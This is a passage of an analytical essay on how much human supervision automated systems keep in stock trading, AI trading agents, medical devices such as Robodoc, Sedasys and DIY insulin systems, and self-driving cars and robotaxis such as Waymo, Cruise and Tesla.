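Harm to other people is a second reason for a mandate, though it fits the Knight case less well. Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10 percent, and as a result some investors got worse prices while others got better ones. Most of the loss fell on Knight and its shareholders, who already had a strong reason to want a working limit. Knight seems to have overlooked the danger, and dangers that a firm overlooks will often go undetected under a rule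 that leaves each firm to assess its own controls.

Individual traders could not opt out of market-wide halts and price bands. Exchanges wrote many of these limits, and regulators approved or coordinated them. Traders had chosen unsupervised order entry because it was faster. Regulators required hard limits on it, but neither they nor the exchanges tried to bring back human approval of each order.

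### AI agents in trading

Older trading algorithms follow fixed strategies. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from AI agents that can set intermediate goals, use other software and change strategy as the market changes. Such an agent could read company reports, decide which shares to buy and place the orders.

Gong (2026) reports in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that by April 2026 financial firms were experimenting with AI systems mainly for research, document analysis, surveillance and parts of the investment process, while more autonomous trading was moving from prototypes to early use. Gong expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working as supervised co-pilots, as monitors, or as tools that execute trades within limits. This forecast is based largely on a conceptual model, not on a count of what firms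 have bought, and its term "bounded autonomy" covers both supervision and fixed limits.

Some of the methods that make an agent cautious are not hard limits. Aldridge and colleagues describe a common way of training trading agents, in which the reward at time t is

R = r / σ

where r is the return and σ is the recent volatility, a measure of how much prices have been moving. A 2 percent return earns a reward of 2 when volatility is 1 percent, but only 0.5 when it is 4 percent. The agent learns to hold less in turbulent markets, but nothing forces it to. If many agents learned the same habit, they might all sell when volatility rose, much as portfolio insurers did in 1987. Gong also argues that the risk to the financial system depends on how similar and how closely connected the agents are, and not just on how capable each one is.

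The market access rule applies to an AI agent's orders just as it does to any others that reach an American stock exchange through a broker. The broker's checks can stop an agent from sending a million duplicate orders, but they will let through a foolish purchase that is within the credit limit. Someone has to understand the reason for the purchase to catch that mistake.

Many agents would trade slowly enough for a person to approve each purchase. When an agent spends several minutes reading reports before it trades, the fund would lose little by waiting for an employee's approval. If funds drop that approval, they are more likely to do so because of the employee's wages and a belief that it adds little than because of the delay.

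## Medical devices that act on their own, 1992 to 2026

A company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a machine that operates on patients or gives them drugs. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But approval does not guarantee sales. Johnson & Johnson spent eleven years getting a sedation machine through the FDA and withdrew it less than two years after launch. During the same period, people with diabetes were building automated insulin systems that no regulator had approved.

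### Robodoc and da Vinci

To fit an artificial hip, a surgeon hollows out the top of the thighbone, usually by hammering in a series of rasps, and pushes a metal stem into the cavity. Robodoc, a robot that grew out of research at IBM, milled the cavity instead. The surgeon first chose the implant and its position on a CT scan. In the early version, the robot located the leg using three pins in the bone. It then cut the planned shape by itself while the surgeon watched and could stop it, so this was supervised automation.

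The first Robodoc operation, in November 1992, took nearly six hours, about twice as long as usual, according to an FDA article. One in February 1993 took two hours and 40 minutes, about as long as surgery by hand. European hospitals could buy Robodoc from 1996, but the FDA did not clear it until August 2008, according to the blog post *ROBODOC advances* (2011). *The FDA clearance of the ROBODOC system* (2008) reports that surgeons had used it in more than 24,000 joint replacements by then. Hospitals had installed only about 50 Robodocs by the early 2000s.

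The da Vinci robot, which the FDA cleared in 2000, is hardly automated. The surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and instruments inside the patient copy the movements on a smaller scale. Its manufacturer, Intuitive (2026), counted 12,094 installed systems at the end of September 2026, 12 percent more than a year earlier. They cost around $2 million each, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Intuitive Surgical (Q3 results)*.

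These totals are weak evidence that surgeons rejected autonomy, because the two robots did different jobs. Surgeons use da Vinci on the prostate, womb, bowel, gallbladder and other organs, whereas Robodoc prepared bones for hip and later knee implants. A robot with more uses can cost less per operation, because the hospital can use it more often. Over seven years, a $2 million robot costs about $950 an operation in a hospital that uses it 300 times a year and about $5,700 in one that uses it 50 times a year. Da Vinci also made keyhole surgery easier for surgeons who found the ordinary instruments awkward, while Robodoc did a job that took surgeons a few minutes with a rasp.

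Robodoc's results were mixed. Honl and colleagues randomly assigned 154 patients to robotic or hand surgery. *Evidence for robots* reports that the system failed in 18 percent of the robotic operations, and the surgeon had to finish by hand. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty* reports that 18 percent of the remaining robot patients later dislocated the new hip, compared with 4 percent after hand surgery, and 15 percent needed a repeat operation, compared with 3 percent. But two American trials found equal hip scores with and without the robot, according to the clearance document in Innolitics' *K072629 · Integrated Surgical Systems, Inc. · OJP · Aug 6, 2008 · Neurology*.

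The evidence for da Vinci was not strong either. In ROLARR, a trial published in 2017 with 471 rectal cancer patients, surgeons had to switch to open surgery in 8.1 percent of robotic operations and 12.2 percent of ordinary keyhole operations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since da Vinci sold well anyway, disappointing trials alone probably don't explain why Robodoc failed.

Robodoc's maker also ran short of money. Eight German patients sued it in California, claiming muscle, nerve and bone damage. A court dismissed the case, but the company then suspended operations to look for capital, according to AORN's *Surgical Robots*. *ROBODOC advances* attributes the company's money problems to the cost of further testing for the FDA. The robot's autonomy may have contributed, since an interview in the business magazine Comstock's attributes much of the company's financial history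 to its being the first to ask the FDA to allow an autonomous surgical robot. By then, American hospitals were advertising da Vinci to patients.

Mako, a robot for joint replacement, is a closer comparison. The surgeon holds the cutting tool, and the robot's arm resists if the tool strays outside the planned area. Mako has sold far better than Robodoc, which suggests that orthopaedic surgeons prefer to hold the tool themselves. But Mako may also have sold better because it came later and has had a large manufacturer's backing since 2013.

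### How Sedasys sedated patients

Sedasys was a machine for sedating patients during a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy, an examination of the gullet and stomach. It gave propofol, which wears off quickly but can stop breathing. The American label for propofol restricts its administration to people trained in general anaesthesia, so nurses working with a gastroenterologist normally used midazolam and an opioid instead. Sedasys was meant to let them use propofol.

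The team entered a dose rate, initially no more than 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute (6 mg a minute for an 80 kg patient). The machine calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight, gave it over three minutes, and then continued at the chosen rate. If the patient was uncomfortable, the nurse could press a button to give an extra 20 mg, but then had to wait 90 seconds before giving another.

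The machine prompted the patient to squeeze a handset and limited dose increases according to the response. Only a person could raise the dose, though the machine could lower it without one. If the patient's blood oxygen fell to 92 percent, the machine paused the drug and later resumed it at a lower rate. If blood oxygen fell much further or breathing stopped, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. The nurse could still give an extra dose during an alarm, after a warning.

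Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon tested Sedasys in a 2007 trial of 1,000 patients at eight sites, half of whom received the usual sedation instead. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) gives the results. The main measure combined how far and for how long a patient's oxygen level fell below 90 percent, so a level of 85 percent for 20 seconds would score about 100.

| | Sedasys | Usual sedation |
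|---|---|---|
| Average oxygen score, colonoscopy | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Average oxygen score, upper endoscopy | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Recovery after colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Doctors' satisfaction, colonoscopy | 92 out of 100 | 76 out of 100 |
| Patients sedated more deeply than intended | 2.4% | 1.0% |

The differences in the second and last rows could be due to chance. The two groups also received different drugs, which is a larger problem. Propofol would probably have shortened recovery whoever gave it, so the trial is good evidence for Sedasys and propofol together but provides little evidence about the automation itself. Ethicon also did not compare the machine with anaesthetists giving propofol, the people it might replace.

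### Why Sedasys failed

An FDA advisory panel voted 8–2 in May 2009 to recommend approving Sedasys, with conditions, but the agency rejected it in 2010. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had objected to a lack of safety data and welcomed the rejection, according to *ASA Responds to FDA’s Rejection of Johnson & Johnson’s Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* in Becker's ASC. The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013 for adults who were healthy or had only mild illness. One team member had to manage the sedation and do nothing else, and an anaesthesia professional had to be on site for emergencies.

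MIT Technology Review's *Automated Anesthesiologist Suffers a Painful Defeat* (2016) reports that the anaesthetists' society dropped its opposition once Johnson & Johnson agreed to limit the machine to certain procedures, such as colonoscopies. The concession was small because the company's main trial had tested the machine on only two procedures.

The mandate to have an anaesthetist on site hurt small endoscopy clinics more than large hospitals, which already have anaesthetists in the building. A small clinic would have had to pay one to be there, which removed most of the reason to buy the machine. The FDA was willing to reconsider the rule after two further studies, one to enrol 866 patients and the other 7,430. In the smaller study, a single failure to respond to an alarm would have kept the rule in place. Ethicon ended that study after 51 patients, according to its *Sedasys Post Approval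 Study Users Response to System Alarms*.

Johnson & Johnson launched the machine in October 2014 and withdrew it in March 2016. Only a handful of American hospitals had bought it. *Case study*, from the U.S. government statistics agency NCSES, gives the cause as "no market demand", but its explanation is mostly about restrictions and the anaesthetists' opposition.

Payment rules mattered at least as much. Gapinski (2016) reports that Sedasys cost $150 to $200 a case, while an anaesthesia professional cost $600 or more. But insurers paid the anaesthetist separately, while the hospital had to cover Sedasys out of its fixed payment for the procedure. A hospital that replaced a $600 anaesthetist with $175 of Sedasys supplies would save the insurer $600 and lose $175 itself.

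Hospitals that met all the conditions still disagreed about the machine. Virginia Mason in Seattle used it in more than 8,000 procedures and reported greater efficiency. Loma Linda in California first used it for every eligible colonoscopy patient, then limited it to people who were hard to sedate, because it cost more per case and took longer to set up. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* (Mahmoud and Mason, 2018) adds that its dosing was too slow for quick examinations and that many patients and doctors wanted deeper sedation than the FDA allowed.

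Demand for Sedasys was weak even where the law permitted it, though much of this was due to its price and design. Loma Linda's doctors went back to ordinary sedation for most patients, which did not necessarily involve an anaesthetist. Sales figures from Europe and Canada, where regulators had approved Sedasys in 2010, would help to show how much the American restrictions reduced demand, but the company did not release any.

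### Insulin systems that patients built

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to supply it many times a day. An automated system connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump. Every five minutes or so, a program compares the reading with a target and adjusts the pump. In its simplest form the calculation is

dose = (G − T) / S − A

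where G is the glucose reading, T is the target, S is how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose, and A is the insulin already given that has yet to act. With a reading of 200, a target of 110, S at 45 and 1.2 units still active, the dose is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 units. Without the last term, the program would keep adding insulin while it waited for the earlier doses to work, and the user's glucose could fall dangerously low.

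Meals are difficult for automated insulin systems because food can raise glucose within minutes, while injected insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect. Most systems are therefore "hybrid": the user enters each meal in advance and the program handles the rest. At night the program runs while the user, the only person assigned to watch it, is asleep and relies on dose limits and alarms.

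Patients and their families began sharing designs for automated insulin systems online in 2013 under the slogan "We Are Not Waiting". Dana Lewis, one of the best-known builders, had diabetes and no medical or technical background, according to *From digital health to learning health systems*. The builders connected commercial insulin pumps and glucose sensors to free software that ran on a small computer or a phone. Regulators approved the first commercial hybrid system, Medtronic's 670G, in 2016.

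This group was very small. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* puts it at around 1,500 people in 2019, and *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* at just over 2,200 known users in February 2021. The 2021 figure is roughly one in 4,000 of the about nine million people worldwide with type 1 diabetes. *Open-source technology in the treatment of people living with diabetes mellitus* gives a later estimate of about 10,000. The builders also selected themselves. They had to be able to assemble and maintain the system, and to accept the risk, since open-source licences usually deny liability. *Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine* reports that the FDA warned against unauthorised systems after one patient had an accidental overdose.

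People who built their own insulin delivery systems are still the clearest case in medicine of users wanting more automation than anyone was selling. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* reports that some went beyond the hybrid design and let the software handle meals too. Most kept entering meals themselves. After 2016, users' motives are harder to separate. Many stayed with home-built systems because they were cheaper and easier to adjust, or because the commercial 670G required manual control on sick days.

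*A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* describes one comparison in which 30 people on home-built systems kept their glucose in the target range 78.5 percent of the time, while 38 people on the 670G did so 68.2 percent of the time. But people who build their own pump controller probably manage their diabetes more carefully than most.

In CREATE (2022), a randomised trial with 97 participants, the share of time that blood glucose was in the target range rose from 61 to 71 percent with the patients' open-source software and fell from 58 to 55 percent in the group without automation. A 2019 randomised trial of a commercial system, Tandem's Control-IQ, with 168 participants, also found a rise from 61 to 71 percent, while the comparison group stayed at 59 percent. The patients' software clearly worked, but these trials give little reason to think it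 worked better than a good commercial product.

Commercial automated insulin systems now have hundreds of thousands of users, far more than the home-built ones ever had. They include Control-IQ, Medtronic's 780G, Insulet's Omnipod 5 and the iLet, whose users only have to enter whether a meal is about the usual size for them. In 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, a version of a program that patients had developed themselves.

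### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment prevents most of the blindness this causes. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for the damage in photographs that clinic staff take. It was the first medical AI that could give a diagnostic result without a doctor reviewing the image. It checks for only one disease, and patients who test positive go to an eye specialist.

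In a trial with 900 patients, IDx-DR detected the disease in 87.2 percent of the patients who had it and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those who did not, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. If 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the system would find about 174 of them, miss 26, and send 74 people without it to a specialist. The manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which is unusual. It says more than 1,000 clinics have the system.

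Clinics seem to have made little use of autonomous eye screening. American doctors have had a billing code for it since 2021, but *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5 percent of diabetic patients had any AI-based screening between 2019 and 2023. That period includes two years before the code existed, so the current share may be higher.

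Autonomous screening has professional support, so a lack of it does not explain the low figure. The American Diabetes Association endorsed the screening in its 2020 standards, and the organisation that sets quality measures for health insurers let the test count towards them, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. Patients don't seem to be refusing it either. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) offered it to young people at their diabetes appointment, and all of them completed the exam. In the group that staff referred to an eye doctor instead, 22 percent completed an exam within six months. One of the researchers works for the manufacturer, but bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Much of the gap is also due to the convenience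 of avoiding a second trip, which patients would have avoided too if a human had read the same photographs remotely.

The clinic's costs are a more likely obstacle. The clinic has to buy a camera, train somebody to use it and find time for the test during the appointment. If it earned $45 a test and screened 200 patients a year, it would take in $9,000 before paying for any of this.

### Buyers, workers and patients

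The people who built their own insulin systems were the buyers, the workers and the patients. Automation saved them work day and night, but they would also suffer most from a mistake. They could weigh that benefit against the risk without persuading an employer or an insurer, which helps explain why they acted before the manufacturers did.

Hospitals bought Sedasys, but insurers would have kept much of the saving, and anaesthetists stood to lose work. Patients could be harmed, and hospitals could be sued. Anaesthetists also had the expertise that the FDA needed to judge the risk, so their objections carried weight even though they had an interest in the outcome. Nobody has shown that patients insisted on a human.

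Eye specialists had less to fear from automated screening because it sent them patients who might not otherwise have come. The manufacturer had also taken on much of the legal risk. Uptake still stayed low, so reducing professional opposition and liability was not enough to make clinics buy.

Surgeons have a large say in which robots their hospitals buy, and neither Robodoc nor da Vinci threatened their jobs. When a robot cut by itself, the surgeon was still answerable for the result, and the patient lived with any injury. Surgeons therefore have good reason to want control of the tool, and they have less to gain from giving up that control than a person with diabetes who wants to sleep through the night.

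## Driver assistance and driverless taxis, 1995 to 2026

In July 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for about 98 percent of the 2,849 miles. They operated the accelerator and brakes themselves and watched the road all the way. More than thirty years later, people who buy a car that steers itself still have to watch the road, but several thousand taxis in American cities carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

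### Who watches the road and who takes over

Carmakers and regulators describe the difference using six levels defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE, an engineering standards body, first issued the levels in 2014.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the automation cannot cope |
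|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver is already driving |
| 1 | Driver, with help on one of the two | Driver | Driver, at once |
| 2 | Car | Driver | Driver, at once |
| 3 | Car, within set limits | Car | Driver, when called |
| 4 | Car, within set limits | Car | Car |
| 5 | Car, anywhere | Car | Car |

The levels describe the role a person is meant to have, so someone who looks at a phone while using a level 2 system is still the driver. Level 2 is supervised automation. Level 4 is unsupervised within set limits, and level 5, which nobody sells, would be open-ended automation. According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a person may have to drive a level 4 car for it to reach its destination, but never to keep it safe.

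The driver's job changes most between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, SAE International (2021) tells drivers they "must constantly supervise". They cannot wait for a warning, because the system may miss a hazard altogether. At level 3, they may look away until the car alerts them. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that the car must then give an inattentive driver some time to get ready.

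Mercedes-Benz gave drivers 10 seconds to take over from its level 3 system, Drive Pilot, according to EVMagz. At 40 mph, the system's top speed in the United States, a car covers about 180 metres in that time. At 81 mph, the speed Mercedes wants its next version to reach, it covers about 360 metres. The car has to drive that distance safely after it detects that it cannot continue without the driver. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes would need backup steering, braking and power to turn its current level 2 system into a level 3 one.

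Ten seconds may also be too short for the driver. In a simulator experiment that Natasha Merat and colleagues published in 2014, drivers who had been letting the car drive needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over. Bainbridge had described the same problem in process plants.

Google decided to build cars that would never need a passenger to take over after watching its own employees use cars that needed supervision. Around 2012, it lent some employees cars that drove themselves on freeways. Google told them to pay attention, but cameras in the cars recorded people putting on make-up and playing with their phones, and one man sleeping at 56 mph. In 2016, the project became Waymo, a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet.

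### Mindell's objection

David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT, thought Google was wrong to choose full autonomy. He told Dizikes (2015), in *Should cars be fully driverless?*, that it had proved "a loser of an approach" in many other fields, and said he was arguing from 40 years of examples.

Engineers had expected undersea vehicles to explore by themselves, but better communications made it more useful to keep people in contact with them. Early plans for the Apollo moon missions treated the astronauts as passengers, but the astronauts ended up controlling the landings with a computer's help. Airliners can land automatically in some conditions, but pilots still manage the automatic systems and catch mistakes, including those of air traffic controllers. Mindell argued that the most advanced machines in each field still had a driver or pilot "somewhere in the network". He thought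 Apollo had come close to "the perfect 5" on Sheridan's ten-level scale.

He predicted that the fully driverless car would not be the most successful kind. It would have to identify every nearby object, keep its maps perfectly up to date and avoid every software fault. He also thought people were uncomfortable handing control of driving to a large and secretive company.

### Supervised systems in private cars

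Private buyers have so far done roughly what Mindell expected. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a level 2 system despite its name. It steers, brakes, changes lanes and follows a route on city streets and highways, but the driver must watch throughout. It had 1.74 million paying users at the end of September 2026, 67 percent more than a year earlier, according to ClubAlfa's *Tesla consegna 486.532 auto nel terzo trimestre, ma l'utile crolla del 43%* (2026).

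Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026) reports that more than 75 percent of Tesla's new cars in North America came with FSD in one quarter, up from 55 percent in the previous one. FSD costs $99 a month in the United States. Tesla had by then delivered about ten million cars, including some in countries where FSD was not available, and the number of paying users was about 17 percent of that total.

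These buyers paid for supervised automation when they could have driven by hand. Their choice doesn't show that they wanted to supervise, because Tesla sold no version that would let them stop. Their supervision added no cost for them or Tesla, since they would have been in the car anyway.

Other carmakers set tighter limits on where drivers can use these systems and monitor whether drivers are paying attention. GM's Super Cruise, sold since 2017, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways while a camera checks that they are looking at the road.

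At level 2, the driver is usually responsible for a crash, but the manufacturer can share the blame. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a bystander, Naibel Benavides, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The driver had been using an earlier Tesla system, Autopilot, and had looked down to find a dropped phone.

### Why level 3 sold badly

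Mercedes introduced Drive Pilot in the United States in late 2023. It was the only system there that let a private driver look away from the road, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Mercedes left it out of the new S-Class in 2026 and replaced it with a level 2 system that works in cities as well as on highways.

The law was part of the problem, because Mercedes needed certification state by state and had it only in California and Nevada. But Germany had a single national law allowing level 3, and Mercedes had sold Drive Pilot there since 2022. The German version worked at up to 95 km/h (59 mph) from 2025, but Mercedes still dropped it from the new S-Class because demand was too low, even with the easier legal position.

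Operating limits and price probably did more damage. The American version worked only on certain highways, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph, and cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. A driver who spent half an hour in slow freeway traffic on 220 working days a year, with suitable conditions half the time, would be able to look away for 55 hours a year, at about $45 an hour. FSD costs $1,188 a year and works on most roads, but the driver has to keep watching the road.

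Mercedes cited "middling demand" and high production costs, according to a report quoted on Slashdot. Few people could buy the system, since Mercedes offered it only on the S-Class and the electric EQS. Consumer Reports notes that Mercedes sold about 6,500 S-Class sedans in a year. These buyers were wealthy, and some may have had chauffeurs.

Ricardo Daziano and colleagues surveyed 1,260 Americans and estimated in 2017 that the average household would pay about $3,500 for partial automation and $4,900 for full automation. Many would pay nothing, and others would pay more than $10,000. The extra $1,400 for full automation is less than the price of one year of Drive Pilot, which offered far less automation.

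Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak asked American drivers in 2016 which kind of car they would prefer. About 46 percent chose an ordinary car, 39 percent a partly self-driving one, and only 16 percent a completely self-driving one. Preference may therefore also have held level 3 back, but few respondents had ever seen the self-driving cars they were asked about.

### The Uber death in 2018

Companies testing driverless taxis also needed people to supervise the cars. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone.

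The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms, so the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

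Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. In simulations for the federal investigators, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Uber was relying instead on a person who had almost nothing to do for hours at a time, and a few months earlier it had cut the crew from two employees to one.

The investigators named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision of its operators as a contributing cause. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state. In December 2018 the company resumed testing in Pittsburgh, with two employees in each car and Volvo's braking system switched on. It sold its self-driving business to a competitor, Aurora, in a deal announced in December 2020. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family and faced no criminal charge. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment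 in 2023 and received three years' probation. This is roughly what one would expect from Canellas and Haga's comparison of the supervising driver to a teammate who gets blamed.

### Cruise's crash and closure

GM's Cruise was already carrying paying passengers in San Francisco in driverless taxis when one of them badly injured a woman on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit her first and threw her in front of the taxi, which braked but ran over her. After the taxi stopped, its software classified the crash as a side impact and started the standard response of pulling out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet.

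An attentive driver would probably have got out to look before moving the car. Remote staff could not have checked in time, because the taxi moved again almost immediately. Stopping is usually the safe response to a fault, but Cruise's engineers had programmed the car to clear the road after some collisions, and it could not detect that someone was underneath.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, in part because, it said, the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars. It later admitted to filing a false report with federal regulators. In 2024 Cruise put people back behind the wheel. That December, GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis after spending more than $10 billion on the company. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition,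 and moved the work towards driver assistance.

While Cruise's permits were suspended, California still allowed Waymo to carry passengers in San Francisco without drivers.

### Waymo's service

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in early 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. By November 2026 it served 15 cities.

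Waymo does not publish a full breakdown of its fleet. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates for September, which include more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, and more than 500 in Phoenix. The larger fleets on Bloomberg's list total at least 3,600 cars. This is consistent with a June recall that covered nearly 3,900 Waymo cars, as reported in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

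California requires detailed reports, so its figures are better. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year earlier. But 47.9 percent of the miles in the third quarter were driven without a passenger.

Those figures show why a taxi company would want to remove the supervisor. The average ride was 4.25 miles, and with the empty driving each ride used about 8.2 miles. If a taxi averages 15 mph and a monitor costs $25 an hour, the monitor adds

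(8.2 ÷ 15) × $25 ≈ $13.70

to the cost of each ride. A private driver who supervises his own car adds nothing to its price.

The best safety evidence comes from a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver, up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, Waymo's cars had an estimated 85 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury, though the plausible range ran from 39 to 99 percent. They also had an estimated 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

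Waymo employees did most of this research, but much of the data came from police and federal crash reports, and a difference this large is hard to attribute to the choice of benchmark alone. The study covers too few miles to compare death rates. American drivers have roughly 1.26 fatal crashes or deaths per 100 million miles, depending on the measure, so at that rate we would expect only about 0.7 in the study's 56.7 million miles. The study also predates Waymo's public service on freeways, where its most serious trouble with regulators began.

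### Limits on where the taxis go

Waymo's software confines each taxi to a mapped service area, and passengers cannot book rides beyond it. Waymo can extend the area quickly. Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026) reports that in late October 2026 the company set out to add nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week. But passengers in Los Angeles could not take a Waymo taxi to the airport, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

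A driverless taxi confined to a mapped area can still enter a construction zone that appears there overnight. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove into closed work zones, and resumed in July with new software. On November 5, three of its taxis entered another closed zone near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo taxi in San Francisco tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

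The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The company can still run taxis without drivers on surface streets, and it is still testing on freeways with people behind the wheel. California restricted where the cars can drive without a human, but did not require one in every taxi. Losing the freeways may make rides longer and change what they cost.

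### Help from a distance

A Waymo car that cannot interpret a situation can request help from a remote employee, who might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car still does the driving. In February 2026 Waymo told a U.S. senator that about 70 of these employees were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, an arrangement much like a metro control room's.

Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. That is once every 206 miles. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise's staff had intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, although the two companies may not have counted help in the same way. If each Waymo stop took two minutes of someone's time, an average of only two or three people would have been helping the whole California fleet at any given time.

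The average does not reflect the risk that many cars will need help at once. When a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that staff fell behind, and taxis stopped in the streets.

### Tesla and the Chinese operators

Tesla removed its supervisors more gradually. It started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. Early in 2026 it began removing these monitors from some rides. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* reported observers' claims that the monitors were now following in other cars, but nobody had officially confirmed the purpose of those cars.

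*Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors in the cars by August. Tesla had also opened unsupervised service in Dallas and Houston in April and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, according to *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (The Standard, 2026). In September Tesla introduced the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Austin had more than 300 Cybercabs by October, and Cybercab service reached Dallas in November.

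苏 (2026) reports in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* that Tesla's taxis had covered nearly 3.2 million km (2 million miles) without a driver by the end of September. Waymo drove more than 16 times as far in California in the third quarter alone. Tesla's record is too short to show whether its taxis are as safe as Waymo's.

In China, Baidu's Apollo Go was giving more than 250,000 driverless rides a week at its busiest by October 2025, a scale similar to Waymo's. Two smaller companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, each had about a thousand taxis around the end of that year. All three also operate or test abroad, especially in the Gulf. Chinese city governments license the services area by area and have promoted them, so their growth reflects public policy as well as demand.

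### What passengers chose

San Francisco is the best place to look for a preference among passengers, because they can order either a Waymo or a ride with a human driver. Obi, an app that compares fares, found that a Waymo ride there cost $19.69 on average in late 2025, compared with $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft. A year earlier, the market research firm YipitData estimated that Waymo had about 22 percent of bookings within its San Francisco service area, roughly the same as Lyft.

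Many people therefore chose the car without a driver when it cost more. Tips reduce the difference, since a passenger who tips an Uber driver 15 percent pays about $20.09. Some passengers may also have wanted privacy, a newer car or the novelty of the ride. A passenger who wants to be alone in the car does prefer unsupervised service, but that preference has little to do with trusting software more than people.

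Apollo Go has one of its largest services in Wuhan. According to press reports in 2024, a 10 km ride there cost 4 to 16 yuan in a driverless car, compared with 18 yuan or more with a human driver. Passengers who would have preferred a driver might still have taken the driverless car because it was cheaper.

People in cities without the service also wanted it. Tens of thousands signed up before Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). They are probably keener on driverless taxis than their neighbours, but a taxi company can prosper with a minority of passengers, and everyone else can still order a taxi with a driver.

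### Mindell's claim eleven years later

Mindell was right that people would stay somewhere in the network. Waymo employs them to answer questions, rescue stuck cars and clean the seats. But almost any machine, however autonomous, would fit that prediction. An employee who helps a car once every 206 miles is not watching the road, and passengers have accepted a service in which nobody in the car is watching it either. Mindell also predicted that people would be too uncomfortable to give up control to a large company. That has not held up well among taxi passengers, though they never controlled the car in an ordinary taxi.

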